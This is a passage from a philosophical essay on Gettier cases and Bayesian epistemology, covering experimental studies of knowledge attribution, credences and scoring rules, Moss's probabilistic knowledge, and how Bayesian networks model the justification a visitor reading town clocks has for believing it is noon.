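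They used this method to test a Bayesian theory of how people attribute knowledge. The theory predicts that when a character reaches a justified true belief but has made a mistaken assumption along the way, whether people attribute knowledge to the character depends on the kind of mistake. In the first experiment, readers did not treat characters as knowing when there were counterfeit objects around. In the second, readers did treat characters as knowing when someone had intentionally replaced the evidence.

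A simplified calculation shows how probabilities could produce this difference. We correct a character's mistaken assumption and work out how likely her belief is to be true, given her evidence. Henry assumes that, say, 99 in 100 things that look like barns are barns. But there are three façades for every real barn, so the probability that he is looking at a barn, given how it looks, is 0.25. In another case, a walker reads a ranger's note saying that there is water in the gorge. The ranger's notes are right 99 per cent of the time. Unknown to her, the ranger's colleague has replaced the note with a copy, and the colleague copies correctly 99 per cent of the time. The copy still has about a 0.98 chance of being right (0.99 × 0.99), so her mistake about who wrote the note hardly matters, like Hans's slight miscount of his audience.

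Another possible explanation is that readers deny knowledge whenever a character is right by luck. Powell and colleagues tested this with stories in which the evidence was replaced by accident, so that the characters were lucky to be right. If only luck mattered, readers should have treated these characters like those with false beliefs. Instead, readers misremembered "thought" as "knew" more often for the lucky characters than for those with false beliefs. So luck isn't the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. Good evidence can't be the whole explanation either, if most people deny knowledge to the lottery ticket holder, who has made no mistake that needs correcting.

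The memory test also has weaknesses. According to Hall and colleagues, Powell's team found that only 25 per cent of participants attributed knowledge to Emma, even in the ordinary version of her story. If that figure counts memory errors, we should expect it to be low, because many readers will remember the right word whatever they think of Emma. It therefore doesn't measure the proportion of people who think that Emma knows. Differences between versions are more informative, though readers might also remember "knew" because Emma seemed sure of herself.

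### What the answers can settle

Experiments like these are strong evidence against JTB as a description of how people use the word "know", because most people deny knowledge in at least some cases where a belief is reasonable and true. They also make it unlikely that only Western philosophers reach this verdict. But Machery and colleagues warn against concluding that everyone has the same concept of knowledge. People in two countries could both deny that Paul knows where his wife is while thinking about knowledge in different ways. The same researchers argue in *Gettier Was Framed!* (2018) that the way a case is presented also affects people's verdicts, so the results of a single survey may reflect its design as much as the concept.

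Many philosophers would not treat ordinary usage as decisive anyway. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whom Turri and colleagues quote, thought that ordinary language is "not the last word" and that we can improve on it, but that it is "the first word". Suppose a survey found that nearly everyone would say a man could learn the time from a stopped clock. An inquirer would still need a way to distinguish him from someone with a working clock. If everyone instead denied that he knew the time, whether inquirers need a concept that excludes him would still depend on what they want the concept to do.

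Psychologists can help with this by studying what people use judgements about knowledge for. In *Who knows what?*, Mercier, Morin and colleagues (2026) treat such judgements as Bayesian inferences about how competent other people are, and connect them with how people search for information. Someone choosing whom to ask about the gorge usually can't check whether a particular belief is true or lucky, so she has to judge who is likely to have the right answer. A person who was right once by luck is a poor choice for the next question.

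## Do Gettier cases disappear when beliefs become probabilities?

In Gettier's second case, Smith believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, and he is right only because Brown happens to be in Barcelona. A Bayesian might suspect that the puzzle comes from describing Smith too crudely, as someone who simply believes things, and that it will disappear if we give him credences instead. Suppose he has credence 0.95 that Jones owns a Ford and 0.02 that Brown is in Barcelona, and treats the two as independent, so that learning about one wouldn't change his credence in the other.

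| Possibility | Smith's credence | Is his "either … or" belief true? |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, and Brown in Barcelona | 0.019 | Yes |
| Ford, and Brown elsewhere | 0.931 | Yes |
| No Ford, and Brown in Barcelona | 0.001 | Yes |
| No Ford, and Brown elsewhere | 0.049 | No |

His credence in the disjunction (the whole "either … or" statement) is 0.951, the sum of the first three rows. That figure is right because it follows from his other credences by the laws of probability, and he has good evidence about Jones's cars.

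But the third row describes what actually happened, and it contributes only 0.001 of the 0.951. If Smith learned that Jones has no Ford, he would rule out the first two rows, and his credence in the disjunction would fall to 0.001 / 0.050 = 0.02, which was already his credence that Brown is in Barcelona.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) points out that Smith should be slightly more confident of the disjunction than that Jones owns a Ford, however unlikely it is that Brown is in Barcelona, so his belief in the disjunction isn't simply derived from his belief about the car. On the threshold view, this allows a new version of the case. If the cut-off for belief were 0.9505, Smith would believe the disjunction without believing that Jones owns a Ford. He would then have no false belief about the car to reason from, but he still wouldn't know that the disjunction was true.

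### A mistake about "or"?

One reply, from online discussions of Bayesian reasoning, is that people who deny that Smith knows are making a mistake about probability. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone. Here they would be making the opposite mistake, judging "A or B" to be less likely than A. Adding a random claim about Barcelona makes Smith's belief sound far-fetched, but it actually makes the belief slightly more likely to be true.

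Some people may well make this mistake, but it doesn't explain why they deny that Smith knows. Readers are told that Brown is in Barcelona, so they are sure the disjunction is true, yet they still say Smith doesn't know it. Their verdict also changes even if the probability stays the same. If Jones did own a Ford and Brown were in Boston, Smith's credence would still be 0.951, but most fallibilists would agree that he knew. Zagzebski's case of Mary, who mistakes her brother-in-law for her husband, doesn't involve a disjunction.

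### Believing in proportion to the evidence

In *No Justification for SMITH's Incidentally True Beliefs*, Schramm (2021) argues that Smith's belief isn't justified. In his view, a belief is justified if the evidence supports it more than its negation and the person believes it because she recognizes this. He rejects Gettier's assumption that deduction always passes justification on to the conclusion, and holds that someone who deduces something from an uncertain belief must also check the conclusion against the evidence.

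Smith has no idea where Brown is, so Schramm infers that Smith's evidence supports "Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona" no more than it supports "Jones owns a Ford or Brown is *not* in Barcelona". If Smith believes only the first, he is favouring Barcelona for no reason, and his belief is true but unjustified. If he believes both, together they amount to the belief that Jones owns a Ford, because Brown must be either in Barcelona or not. That belief is justified but false. Schramm concludes that, either way, Smith has no belief that is both justified and true.

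He treats Gettier's other case in the same way. A conscientious person asked about the job would say that Jones will get it and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, rather than say cryptically that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket.

The numbers don't support this argument. The two disjunctions are equally probable only if Brown is as likely to be in Barcelona as not, in which case each has probability 0.975. If Smith's credence that Brown is in Barcelona is 0.02, the first disjunction has probability 0.951 and the second 0.999. In both cases the first is far more probable than its negation, so it passes the check that Schramm recommends. It also passes if "support" means how far the evidence raises a probability. If Smith's credence that Jones owns a Ford was 0.10 before he had any evidence, his credence in the first disjunction was about 0.12, and the evidence raised it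 to 0.951.

Schramm could still object to believing the first disjunction without the second. But Smith can believe both, and also that Jones owns a Ford. Two of these three beliefs are false, because Jones has no Ford and Brown is in Barcelona. The first disjunction is still true and well supported, just as a historian's other claims can be true when some in her book are mistaken. Smith still doesn't know that the first disjunction is true.

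Schramm is right that Smith's evidence makes the disjunction probable almost entirely by making the claim about the Ford probable. But this dependence between Smith's opinions doesn't make 0.951 too high a probability for the disjunction. Schramm also doesn't claim to have rescued JTB. He accepts that some justified beliefs will be true by luck as long as justification falls short of certainty, and he advises philosophers to stop looking for a definition of knowledge and work on standards of justification.

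### Knowledge of the lowest grade

Another way to defend JTB is to say that Smith does know the disjunction, but only weakly. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019) propose this in *Learning Ex Nihilo*, as part of a theory of how people and AI systems could learn by reasoning from very little information. They count only the acquisition of knowledge as learning, and they define knowledge as justified true belief, so they need an answer to Gettier. They propose that knowledge comes in five strengths, from 1 (more likely than not) to 5 (certain). In their view, Smith knows the disjunction at strength 1, because his argument for it supports belief only at that level.

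Grades of knowledge suit anyone who thinks that people know things without being certain of them. A man who has seen the water in the gorge seems to know about it better than a man who has only heard about it. But it isn't clear why a belief with probability 0.951 should get the lowest grade, when that grade would fit a belief with probability 0.51 just as well.

The bigger problem is that the grade depends on the strength of Smith's argument, which would be the same if Jones really owned a Ford. So Smith gets the same grade whether or not he is right by luck. Suppose he also sees a document that names Jones as the car's owner, and his credence that Jones owns a Ford rises to 0.9999. His credence in the disjunction is then about 0.99990, which ought to earn a much higher grade. But if the document is a forgery, he is still right only because Brown is in Barcelona, so the new evidence has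 raised his grade without making him any less lucky.

### Predictions that come true in the wrong way

Forecasters have a practical reason to care about this kind of luck, because they want to know whose methods to trust next time. *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, describes a fencer who predicts that she will win a bout to 15 touches. She loses 14 touches in a row, and then the referee disqualifies her opponent for brutality. She wins, but her prediction hardly deserves credit. In a second version, she scores the first 14 touches before her opponent is disqualified for throwing his mask across the hall. The post recommends not giving her credit here either, even though she would probably have won anyway. It suggests making more specific predictions instead, such as "I will score more points than my opponent" and "I will win the bout".

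We can apply this advice to Smith with the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −log₂(c), where c is her credence in what turned out to be true. The penalty is zero for a credence of 1 and grows as the credence shrinks. If we score Smith only on the disjunction, his penalty is about 0.07, which is excellent. If we score him on the four possibilities in the table, his penalty is about 10, because he gave the actual one a credence of 0.001. Someone who knew a coin was fair and watched it land heads ten times in a row would get almost the same penalty. Smith's mistake about the car shows up only in the second score.

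Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the fencer's prediction deserves credit. One argued that we should judge a prediction by the probability the forecaster's evidence supported, regardless of the outcome. Smith did well by that standard, but he would have done equally well if he had been wrong, so it measures justification, not luck. Another pointed out that if the fencer is betting on the bout, every way of winning should count. Similarly, a person who bets on Smith's disjunction gets paid whichever half is true.

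Smith's low credence in the way his belief is true does not by itself show that he lacks knowledge. A woman who knows that one of 1,000 lottery tickets will win gives each ticket a credence of 0.001. Whichever ticket wins, she gave that outcome a credence of only 0.001, as Smith did with his, yet she knew that some ticket would win.

The two differ in how their confidence would change if they learned more. She can learn that 999 tickets lost and remain sure that some ticket won. Smith's credence would drop from 0.951 to 0.02 if he learned just one fact, that Jones has no Ford. The same comparison distinguishes Hans from Watson, which earlier tests couldn't do. Hans miscounted his audience, but he would still be confident that he had enough handouts if he learned the correct number. Watson would lose his confidence that the murderer has a limp if he learned that the murderer had no limp at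 the time of the crime.

This suggests that a person knows something only if her credence in it stays high when she learns more of the truth. This is the no-defeaters condition in terms of probability, and it has the same weakness. Some truths are misleading, such as the fact that a confused ranger has called the gorge dry, so we would still have to decide which truths the condition covers.

Another LessWrong post, *Gettier in Zombie World*, tries to avoid this by supplying all the truths at once. It proposes that someone knows something only if she can reach it by a chain of probabilistic reasoning in which every probability is close to the one a fully informed reader would assign. Smith doesn't meet this condition, because he assigns 0.95 to the claim about the Ford and the reader would assign 0. The proposal also explains why we can see a problem with Smith's belief that he can't, since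 anyone reading a Gettier case has more information than the person in it.

But a fully informed reader gives every truth a credence of 1 and every falsehood a credence of 0. If "close" means within 0.04, then nobody can know anything to which she gives a credence of 0.95. And any belief that is close enough to the reader's credence must be true, so the separate truth condition becomes redundant, as it did with other conditions that guarantee truth.

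The case of Henry, who looks at a real barn among barn façades, raises a further difficulty. To judge how good his evidence is, the reader must set aside the fact that he is looking at a barn and ask how likely it is that something other than a barn would look like this. The answer depends on whether she takes the façades into account. The post accepts this and suggests that people disagree about Henry because they answer that question differently. That may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't settle who is right.

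### Can a credence be knowledge?

All these proposals concern how credences bear on Smith's knowledge of an ordinary fact. In her book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, Moss (2018) proposes, more radically, that a credence can itself be knowledge. On her view, a credence of 0.4 that it is raining can be knowledge in the same way as a full belief. This contradicts what Pavese, in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action*, calls a standard assumption in epistemology, that nobody can know something by only partially believing it.

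*Probabilistic Knowledge*, Easwaran's (2018) review of the book, gives an example of what such knowledge could do. A woman can know that a restaurant is probably to the left without knowing that it *is* to the left. Her knowledge of the probability explains why it would be irrational for her to turn right.

Moss also distinguishes knowledge from mere justification among credences. She applies this distinction to a case in which the organizers of a rodeo know that 60 per cent of the spectators climbed over the fence without paying. They sue one spectator, Elwood, in a civil court, where they only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. The statistics justify a credence of 0.6 that Elwood climbed the fence. Moss holds that the organizers still don't *know* that it is 0.6 likely that he did, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistics about the crowd.

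Yet she allows someone to know that a bird is yellow because 90 per cent of the birds with that call are yellow. According to Easwaran's review, the difference is that law or morality requires us to consider the possibility that a particular person differs from the group. So this application is more about what we owe to spectators than about luck.

Credences can also be right by luck. In *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, his comments on Moss's book, MacFarlane (2019) counts it in Moss's favour that one can construct Gettier cases for partial beliefs. Suppose a hiker reads on a noticeboard that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, and adopts a credence of 0.7. The forecasters who supply the board are very good, but today an assistant lost their forecast and wrote down the first number he thought of, which happened to be theirs. The hiker's credence is reasonable, but it matches the one the forecasters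 reached from the best available evidence only by coincidence.

The façade case has a counterpart too. Suppose the assistant wrote invented figures on every board in the park except one, and the hiker happened to read that one. Her credence comes from the real forecast in the normal way, but she could easily have read an invented figure. People who deny that Henry knows he is looking at a barn should presumably also deny that she knows how likely rain is.

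### What it would mean for a probability to be true

The hiker's 0.7 can be right by luck only if there is some sense in which it can be right. Knowledge is factive, so she can know that rain is 0.7 likely only if that is true. But it will either rain or not, and neither outcome alone would make it true that rain was 0.7 likely.

On Moss's account, to believe that rain is 0.7 likely is to have credence 0.7 in rain. She represents what the hiker believes by the set of all probability assignments that give rain 0.7, and the hiker believes it if her own credences are in that set. Moss rejects the view that the hiker's belief is about something else, such as how often it rains in weather like this or how strongly the evidence points to rain, which would make it true or false in the ordinary way.

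Calling such a belief true is then a way of endorsing it. If someone says that the hiker knows rain is 0.7 likely, he expresses his own credence of 0.7 in rain. Schimmelpfennig (2023), in *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, sums up the resulting account of knowledge as probabilistic belief that is justified, true and not Gettiered. This account keeps the three conditions of JTB and adds a fourth to exclude luck.

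Moss accepts probabilistic knowledge but keeps the standard for ordinary knowledge strict. She thinks that, strictly speaking, someone knows that Paris is the largest city in Europe only if their credences rule out London being larger. When we say that people know such things, we are usually speaking loosely, as when we say that a meeting starts at exactly three o'clock. Easwaran finds this account much more appealing than the threshold view. But if no belief should be certain, then strictly speaking people know at most that such claims are very probable.

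MacFarlane sets out an argument that nobody can know a probability between 0 and 1. In the example, someone has tossed a fair coin and nobody has looked at it.

1. The coin landed either heads or tails.
2. If it landed heads, it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads, because it is certain.
3. If it landed tails, it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads, because it certainly didn't.
4. So it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads, and nobody can know that it is.

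Moss replies that the argument needs a stronger first premise, namely that either "it is certain that it landed heads" or "it is certain that it landed tails" holds. Neither holds for someone who hasn't looked. MacFarlane thinks this is the right kind of reply. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, an unfinished critical note, finds this reply less convincing. It supposes first that the coin landed heads and then that it landed tails, and reaches the same conclusion in each case. Moss could insist on reading each supposition as "it is certain that …", but then the two cases would no longer cover every possibility.

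MacFarlane's own objection involves a man who hasn't yet looked at a coin and says he knows that heads is 0.5 likely. In a minute he will look, and then he will say he knows that heads is *not* 0.5 likely. Since he can only know what is true, these claims can't both be right. So if he thinks he has knowledge now, he must expect that looking at the coin will lead him into error, which is absurd. MacFarlane avoids this by making the truth of such claims relative to the information of whoever is assessing them. Moss refuses to do this, and says that if a spy is not in London, then it is false that he is probably in London, even for someone with excellent evidence that he is.

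The critical note identifies the weak point in this answer. Suppose one woman thinks it will probably rain tomorrow, another thinks it probably won't, and it stays dry. Moss says that the second woman got it right. But if her credence in rain was 0.25, a third woman with credence 0.10 did better, and by Moss's reasoning even 0.10 was too high. Only a credence of 0 would have been fully right. The note concludes that credences can be more or less accurate, as measured by a scoring rule, but never true. This is the more natural view, and it fits Hájek and Lin's claim that there is no "0.7 way" for the weather to be. It also means that exact intermediate credences, such as the hiker's 0.7, lack the kind of truth that knowledge requires.

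A less precise probabilistic belief avoids this objection and still gives us a Gettier case. Smith thinks it is at least 0.95 likely that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. We know that Brown is in Barcelona, so we are certain of the disjunction and agree that it is at least 0.95 likely. On Moss's account, we can therefore call Smith's belief true. He also has good evidence for it. But he is right only because Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so he doesn't know that the disjunction is at least 0.95 likely, just as he doesn't know that it is true.

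Moss therefore needs a condition that excludes luck, and she adapts the idea of safety, which requires that a belief would also be true in similar situations. MacFarlane doubts that this works, because a credence of 0.5 in heads doesn't seem to be true in a situation where the coin has landed tails. Moss answers that it depends on how we describe the situation. If we say that the coin landed tails, heads isn't 0.5 likely, but if we say only that somebody tossed the coin a bit harder, it is.

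MacFarlane objects that a ticket holder could then lose the knowledge that he has *probably* lost as soon as somebody vividly described his winning. This would rightly baffle the ticket holder, who bought the ticket because he had imagined winning. MacFarlane suggests dropping the safety condition on credences and looking for another condition that rules out luck. On his own theory, all beliefs purely about probability would automatically be safe, as beliefs in mathematical truths are, so safety couldn't exclude the lucky ones.

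Replacing beliefs with probabilities therefore does not remove the luck. Smith's credence would still be 0.951 if Jones owned the car he was driving, so no credence threshold can distinguish the two situations. Smith's other credences, however, show that he would give up the disjunction if he learned that the Ford was rented, and that he was relying on Jones when he should have been relying on Brown.

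## How can a whole network of beliefs justify one belief?

We can see Smith's reliance on Jones only in his other credences. A belief's justification may likewise depend on much more than the piece of evidence that most directly supports it.

A visitor to a town square sees that the tower clock shows noon and believes that it is noon. If asked what justifies his belief, he will probably point to the clock. But the clock supports his belief only because of other things he believes, for example that town clocks usually work and that nobody is repairing this one. We can therefore read "justified" more broadly than "supported by a particular fact", and say that a belief is justified by its relation to everything else the person believes. Two visitors could then see the same clock and be justified to different degrees if their other beliefs differed.

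### Quine on testing beliefs together

The broader reading draws heavily on the work of the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he attacked the assumption that each statement about the world has its own set of experiences that would make it more likely and another that would make it less likely. He thought that our statements are tested against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". He compared everything we believe, from geography to logic, to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. In his view, when an experience conflicts with our beliefs, we have to change some of them, but we have considerable choice about which.

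Physicists faced such a choice in 2011, when the OPERA experiment timed neutrinos, which are very light particles, between CERN and a laboratory in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. As Trpin and Justin recount in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, the result easily passed the usual statistical test for a discovery, but many physicists suspected the measurement rather than the theory of relativity. They turned out to be right when a badly connected fibre-optic cable was found. They could not have known from the timing data alone which belief to give up.

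Quine concluded that a person can keep any belief if she changes enough others, perhaps by insisting that she hallucinated. He also concluded that any belief can be revised, even the logical law that every statement is either true or not true, since some people had proposed dropping it to simplify quantum mechanics. His view goes further than Cromwell's rule, which lets people be certain of logic.

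Quine thought evidence could still favour one belief over another. He observed that people prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible, so some experiences would lead us to give up only the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. This describes what people tend to do, but a theory of justification also has to say how much an experience *should* count against a particular belief, and Quine's picture of beliefs as a fabric includes no way to measure that.

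### The regress of reasons

Another route to the broader reading starts from an old problem about reasons, which BonJour (1978) sets out in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* The most natural way to justify a belief is to give another belief as a reason for it. The visitor believes that it is noon because the clock says so and town clocks are usually right. He believes that they are usually right because they have agreed with his watch, and he trusts his watch because it has agreed with the radio. He needn't have gone through all this in his head. But each reason has to be justified too, since a mere guess can't justify anything. BonJour lists four ways in which the series could turn out:

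1. It ends in beliefs that have no justification.
2. It goes on for ever.
3. It comes back round to beliefs that appeared earlier.
4. It ends in beliefs that are justified, but not by other beliefs about the world.

If the series of justifying beliefs ended in unjustified ones, everything we believe would rest on arbitrary assumptions. If it went on forever, an ordinary person would need infinitely many beliefs. If it went round in a circle, a belief would apparently have to be justified already before it could help to justify itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, foundationalists therefore hold that some beliefs are "basic", meaning that their justification doesn't depend on other beliefs, and that all our other justified beliefs ultimately depend on these.

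Many foundationalists wanted the basic beliefs to be certain. BonJour points out that a basic belief can stop the series without being certain, as long as it is justified well enough. Some foundationalists think that basic beliefs start with only slight support, which grows as more of them turn out to fit together. So foundationalism could be true even if no belief is certain.

BonJour's own objection was that basic beliefs aren't really basic. Suppose the visitor's belief that the clock reads noon is called basic because he can see the clock clearly. Seeing it clearly is a good reason to accept the belief only if beliefs based on clear sight are likely to be true. If the visitor needs a reason to think they are, he needs a further belief about the world, which must be justified in turn. A reliabilist would reply that the visitor's eyesight only has to *be* reliable, whatever he believes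 about it. BonJour wouldn't accept this, because he thought that a person must have access to whatever justifies her beliefs. His objection is strong only against foundationalists who share that assumption.

### Justification by belonging to a system

In his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, BonJour defended coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by cohering with one another. He held that a particular belief is ultimately justified because it belongs to a system of beliefs that is justified as a whole, and that the system is justified because it is coherent. According to *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5* (Hauptli, 2013), he denied that this made justification circular because he thought justification doesn't pass along a line from one belief to the next. It looks as if it does in conversation because people soon reach a reason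 that everyone present accepts.

Coherence requires more than consistency. In BonJour's example, "All ravens are black", "This bird is a raven" and "This bird is black" support one another. "This chair is brown", "Electrons are negatively charged" and "Today is Thursday" are consistent, but none of them makes the others more likely. BonJour also thought that a system becomes less coherent if it contains unexplained anomalies or divides into unconnected groups of beliefs.

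The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that he said little about how to combine these standards into a single verdict. It also raises the problem that a person's highly coherent system of beliefs could contain one belief that hardly fits the rest. It would be strange if that belief were justified just because the system as a whole is coherent.

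The theory also sets a standard that is hard for people to meet. Alvin Goldman, whom Hauptli quotes, reports that even an ideal computer would need billions of years to check with a truth table whether 138 independent statements are consistent. BonJour simply presumed that people have a roughly correct idea of what they believe. The philosopher Susan Haack notes that he later gave up coherentism because it couldn't give experience its proper role in justifying beliefs.

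*Coherentism, reliability and Bayesian networks* (2000) used probabilistic models to investigate a separate question, whether coherence is any sign of truth. We can also use those models for the more basic task of working out how much other beliefs support a particular belief, instead of judging the whole system at once.

### What a Bayesian network is

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain propositions, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which depend directly on which, with probabilities attached. A node can also stand for a question with several possible answers, such as what time it is. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed these networks for artificial intelligence, and *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) presented them as a model of how people combine evidence from many sources.

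In a network for the visitor, one arrow runs from the time to the clock's reading, and another runs to the reading from whether the clock works. The time and the state of the clock are the "parents" of the reading. As Hartmann explains in *Bayes Nets and Rationality*, no path along the arrows may lead back to where it began. A node without parents gets an ordinary probability, and every other node gets a probability for each combination of its parents' values. To find the probability of any complete state of affairs, we multiply these together:

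P(time, clock's state, reading) = P(time) × P(clock's state) × P(reading | time, clock's state).

Without this structure, a person would need over a billion probabilities to describe 30 yes-or-no propositions, rather than the 240 at most that she needs if no proposition has more than three parents.

Even in a large network, only a few nodes may matter to a particular belief once their values are known, because some arrows between nodes are missing. Suppose rain makes water in the gorge likely, and water makes it likely that a friend will report it. No arrow runs directly from the rain to the report, so if a walker already knows for certain that there is water, she learns nothing more about the rain from her friend's report. Philosophers say that the water "screens off" the report from the rain.

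This makes a Bayesian network different from a web of beliefs, the informal picture that philosophers took from Quine. The strands of the web represent support between beliefs, whereas the arrows in a Bayesian network usually run from causes to effects. The visitor infers the time from the clock's reading, but the arrow runs from the time to the reading, because the time helps determine what a working clock shows. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, therefore calls such a network a model of the environment rather than of the reasoning process.

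A Bayesian network is best understood as a precise model of a small part of Quine's web, which includes everything a person believes, even the laws of logic. Someone who uses a Bayesian network takes the laws of probability for granted and keeps the arrows fixed while she responds to evidence. Nobody could draw a network of all her beliefs, and even if she could, she might not be able to use it. Pearl notes that calculation in networks of every shape is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to be quick for all large networks.

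### Two clocks that read noon

To keep the numbers simple, suppose the visitor knows that it is exactly on the hour, and considers the ten hours from eight in the morning to five in the afternoon equally likely. His credence that it is noon is therefore 0.1. He thinks that the tower clock works with probability 0.99, and that if it has stopped, it is equally likely to show any of the ten hours. Then

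P(it reads noon | it is noon) = 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991,

P(it reads noon | it is another hour) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

He looks up and sees that it reads noon. By conditionalization, his new credence that it is noon is

(0.1 × 0.991) / (0.1 × 0.991 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.0991 / 0.1 = 0.991.

Other credences change too. He thinks a second clock, in a shop window, works as well as the first and fails independently of it. Before he looks at the second clock, his credence that it reads noon rises from 0.1 to about 0.98.

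Pearl shows how to stop two beliefs from endlessly strengthening each other in networks with only one path between any two nodes. The calculation records separately the support each node gets from each neighbour, and never sends support back to the neighbour it came from. In the clock example, the time being noon makes the shop clock's reading more likely, and the reading makes it more likely to be noon. But the visitor's expectation about the shop clock came from the tower clock, so it doesn't count as new evidence about the time, and the visitor would have to look at the shop clock to get any from it.

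He looks, and it does read noon. This reading is also 991 times as likely at noon as at any other hour, so his odds that it is noon rise from about 110 to 1 to about 109,000 to 1, a credence of about 0.99999.

Suppose instead that one master clock drives both clocks, as Norton imagined. In this network, the arrows run from the master clock to each dial, and 0.99 is the probability that the master clock works. Once the visitor has seen the tower clock, he can be sure that the shop clock will read noon, whatever the time is, so seeing it leaves his credence at 0.991.

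If he has no idea how the clocks are connected, he can give each arrangement a credence of 0.5. His credence in noon after seeing both clocks should then be about 0.995.

In every version he has learned that the tower clock and the shop clock both read noon. These same two facts justify a credence of 0.99999 in one network and 0.991 in another. A defender of the simple reading of "justified" could answer that the wiring is a third fact supporting the belief. That is fair, but the list of supporting facts would then also need to include how often clocks stop, what they show when they do, and which hours were likely beforehand. A complete list would describe the belief's place in the network.

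### The chance of being right by luck

After the visitor has seen only the tower clock, there are three possibilities left, which Norton also distinguished.

| Possibility | Visitor's credence |
|---|---|
| The clock works, and it is noon | 0.990 |
| The clock has stopped, and it happens to be noon | 0.001 |
| The clock has stopped, and it is another hour | 0.009 |

The visitor's credence of 0.991 that it is noon is the sum of the first two rows. The middle row describes Russell's stopped clock, so he can calculate from his own network that he has a one in a thousand chance of being in a Gettier case. If he thinks nobody can learn the time from a stopped clock, his credence that he *knows* it is noon should be no higher than 0.990.

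A less reliable clock would make the difference bigger. If the clock worked only half the time, his credence in noon after seeing it would be 0.55, including 0.05 for being right by luck. Smith could do the same calculation from his own credences.

With two independent clocks, there is still about one chance in a thousand that the tower clock has stopped and is right by luck. But in nearly all of those cases the shop clock works. The visitor is then like Hans, whose miscount didn't stop him from knowing he had enough handouts. The chance that both clocks have stopped and both happen to be right is only about one in a million. With a master clock, the chance that the visitor is right by luck remains one in a thousand.

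These figures cover only the kinds of luck that the network includes. If a visitor hasn't considered that a clumsy repairman might have accidentally corrected a clock that was running an hour fast, his 0.001 doesn't include that possibility. He can use the table to judge how seriously to take the possibility that he is in a Gettier case, but not to find out whether he is in one, because the clock would look the same to him in all three rows.

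### How a doubt spreads

Suppose a shopkeeper tells the visitor, who has seen only the tower clock, that the clock has stopped. If he believes her completely, he rules out the top row of the table. The other two rows are in the ratio 1 to 9, so his credence that it is noon falls to 0.1, its value before he looked at the clock. The news is a defeater that cancels exactly the support the clock had given him.

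Learning that the clock had stopped gives him no evidence that it is some other time. Before he looked at the clock, learning this would not have changed his belief about the hour, because the network has no arrow between the hour and whether the clock had stopped. The two become relevant to each other only once he knows the reading, which both helped to produce. Hartmann describes this as a general feature of networks in which two causes have a common effect.

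How much damage the news does depends on the rest of the network.

| What the visitor has learned so far | Credence in noon, independent clocks | Credence in noon, one master clock |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The tower clock reads noon | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| The shop clock also reads noon | 0.99999 | 0.991 |
| The mechanism driving the tower clock has stopped | 0.991 | 0.1 |

He loses the support of only one clock if the two are independent, but of both if they share a mechanism.

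Networks can also quantify the choice that Quine described. Suppose that the clocks are independent, and that the tower clock reads noon while the shop clock reads eleven. At least one has stopped, but he cannot tell which from what he has seen. If he considers them equally reliable, his credence should be about 0.498 for noon and the same for eleven, with the remaining 0.004 spread over the other eight hours. His credence that the tower clock works should fall from 0.99 to about 0.5. If he had initially given the shop clock only a 0.9 probability of working, his credence in noon should still be about 0.91. The physicists who doubted the neutrino result reasoned similarly, since they had far more evidence for relativity than for the soundness of one experiment's equipment.

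But if the visitor had been certain that a master clock drove both dials, he would have given credence 0 to their showing different times. When they did, he couldn't have used the network to decide what to think, and he would have had to redraw its arrows. Quine's web allows for changes that deep, but the rules for calculating within a network don't cover how to make them. A sensible visitor would therefore give some credence to the possibility that the connection between the master clock and a dial was broken.

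### Evidence that is itself uncertain

The visitor has so far been certain of what the clocks read. He doesn't have to be. If he sees the tower clock only from a distance, he may come away with credence 0.9 that it reads noon. If it reads another hour, his credence that it is noon should be 0.001. By Jeffrey's rule, his credence that it is noon should then be

0.991 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.892.

Pearl gives an example in which experts disagree. Three people are suspected of murder, and the police have found the weapon with fingerprints on it. Before the prints go to a laboratory, the credences that each suspect was the last to hold the weapon are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. An examiner reports how well the prints match each suspect, rather than naming one. Her figures are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, which don't need to add up to 1. To use her report, we multiply the credence for each suspect by her figure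 for that suspect, then rescale the results to add up to 1. A second, independent laboratory then reports 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90.

| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before any report | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After the first laboratory's report | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| After both reports | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Nobody has become certain whose prints they are, yet both reports have made a definite difference to what it is reasonable to think.

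A network of beliefs can justify a belief to varying degrees, which suits anyone who thinks knowledge requires justification but not certainty. A visitor reading a clock is justified in being fairly confident of the time after a distant glance, more confident after a clear view, and still more after seeing a second, independent clock. BonJour suggested in a footnote that "knowledge" might be too crude a concept for careful epistemology, and that philosophers might have to speak of degrees of belief and corresponding degrees of justification.

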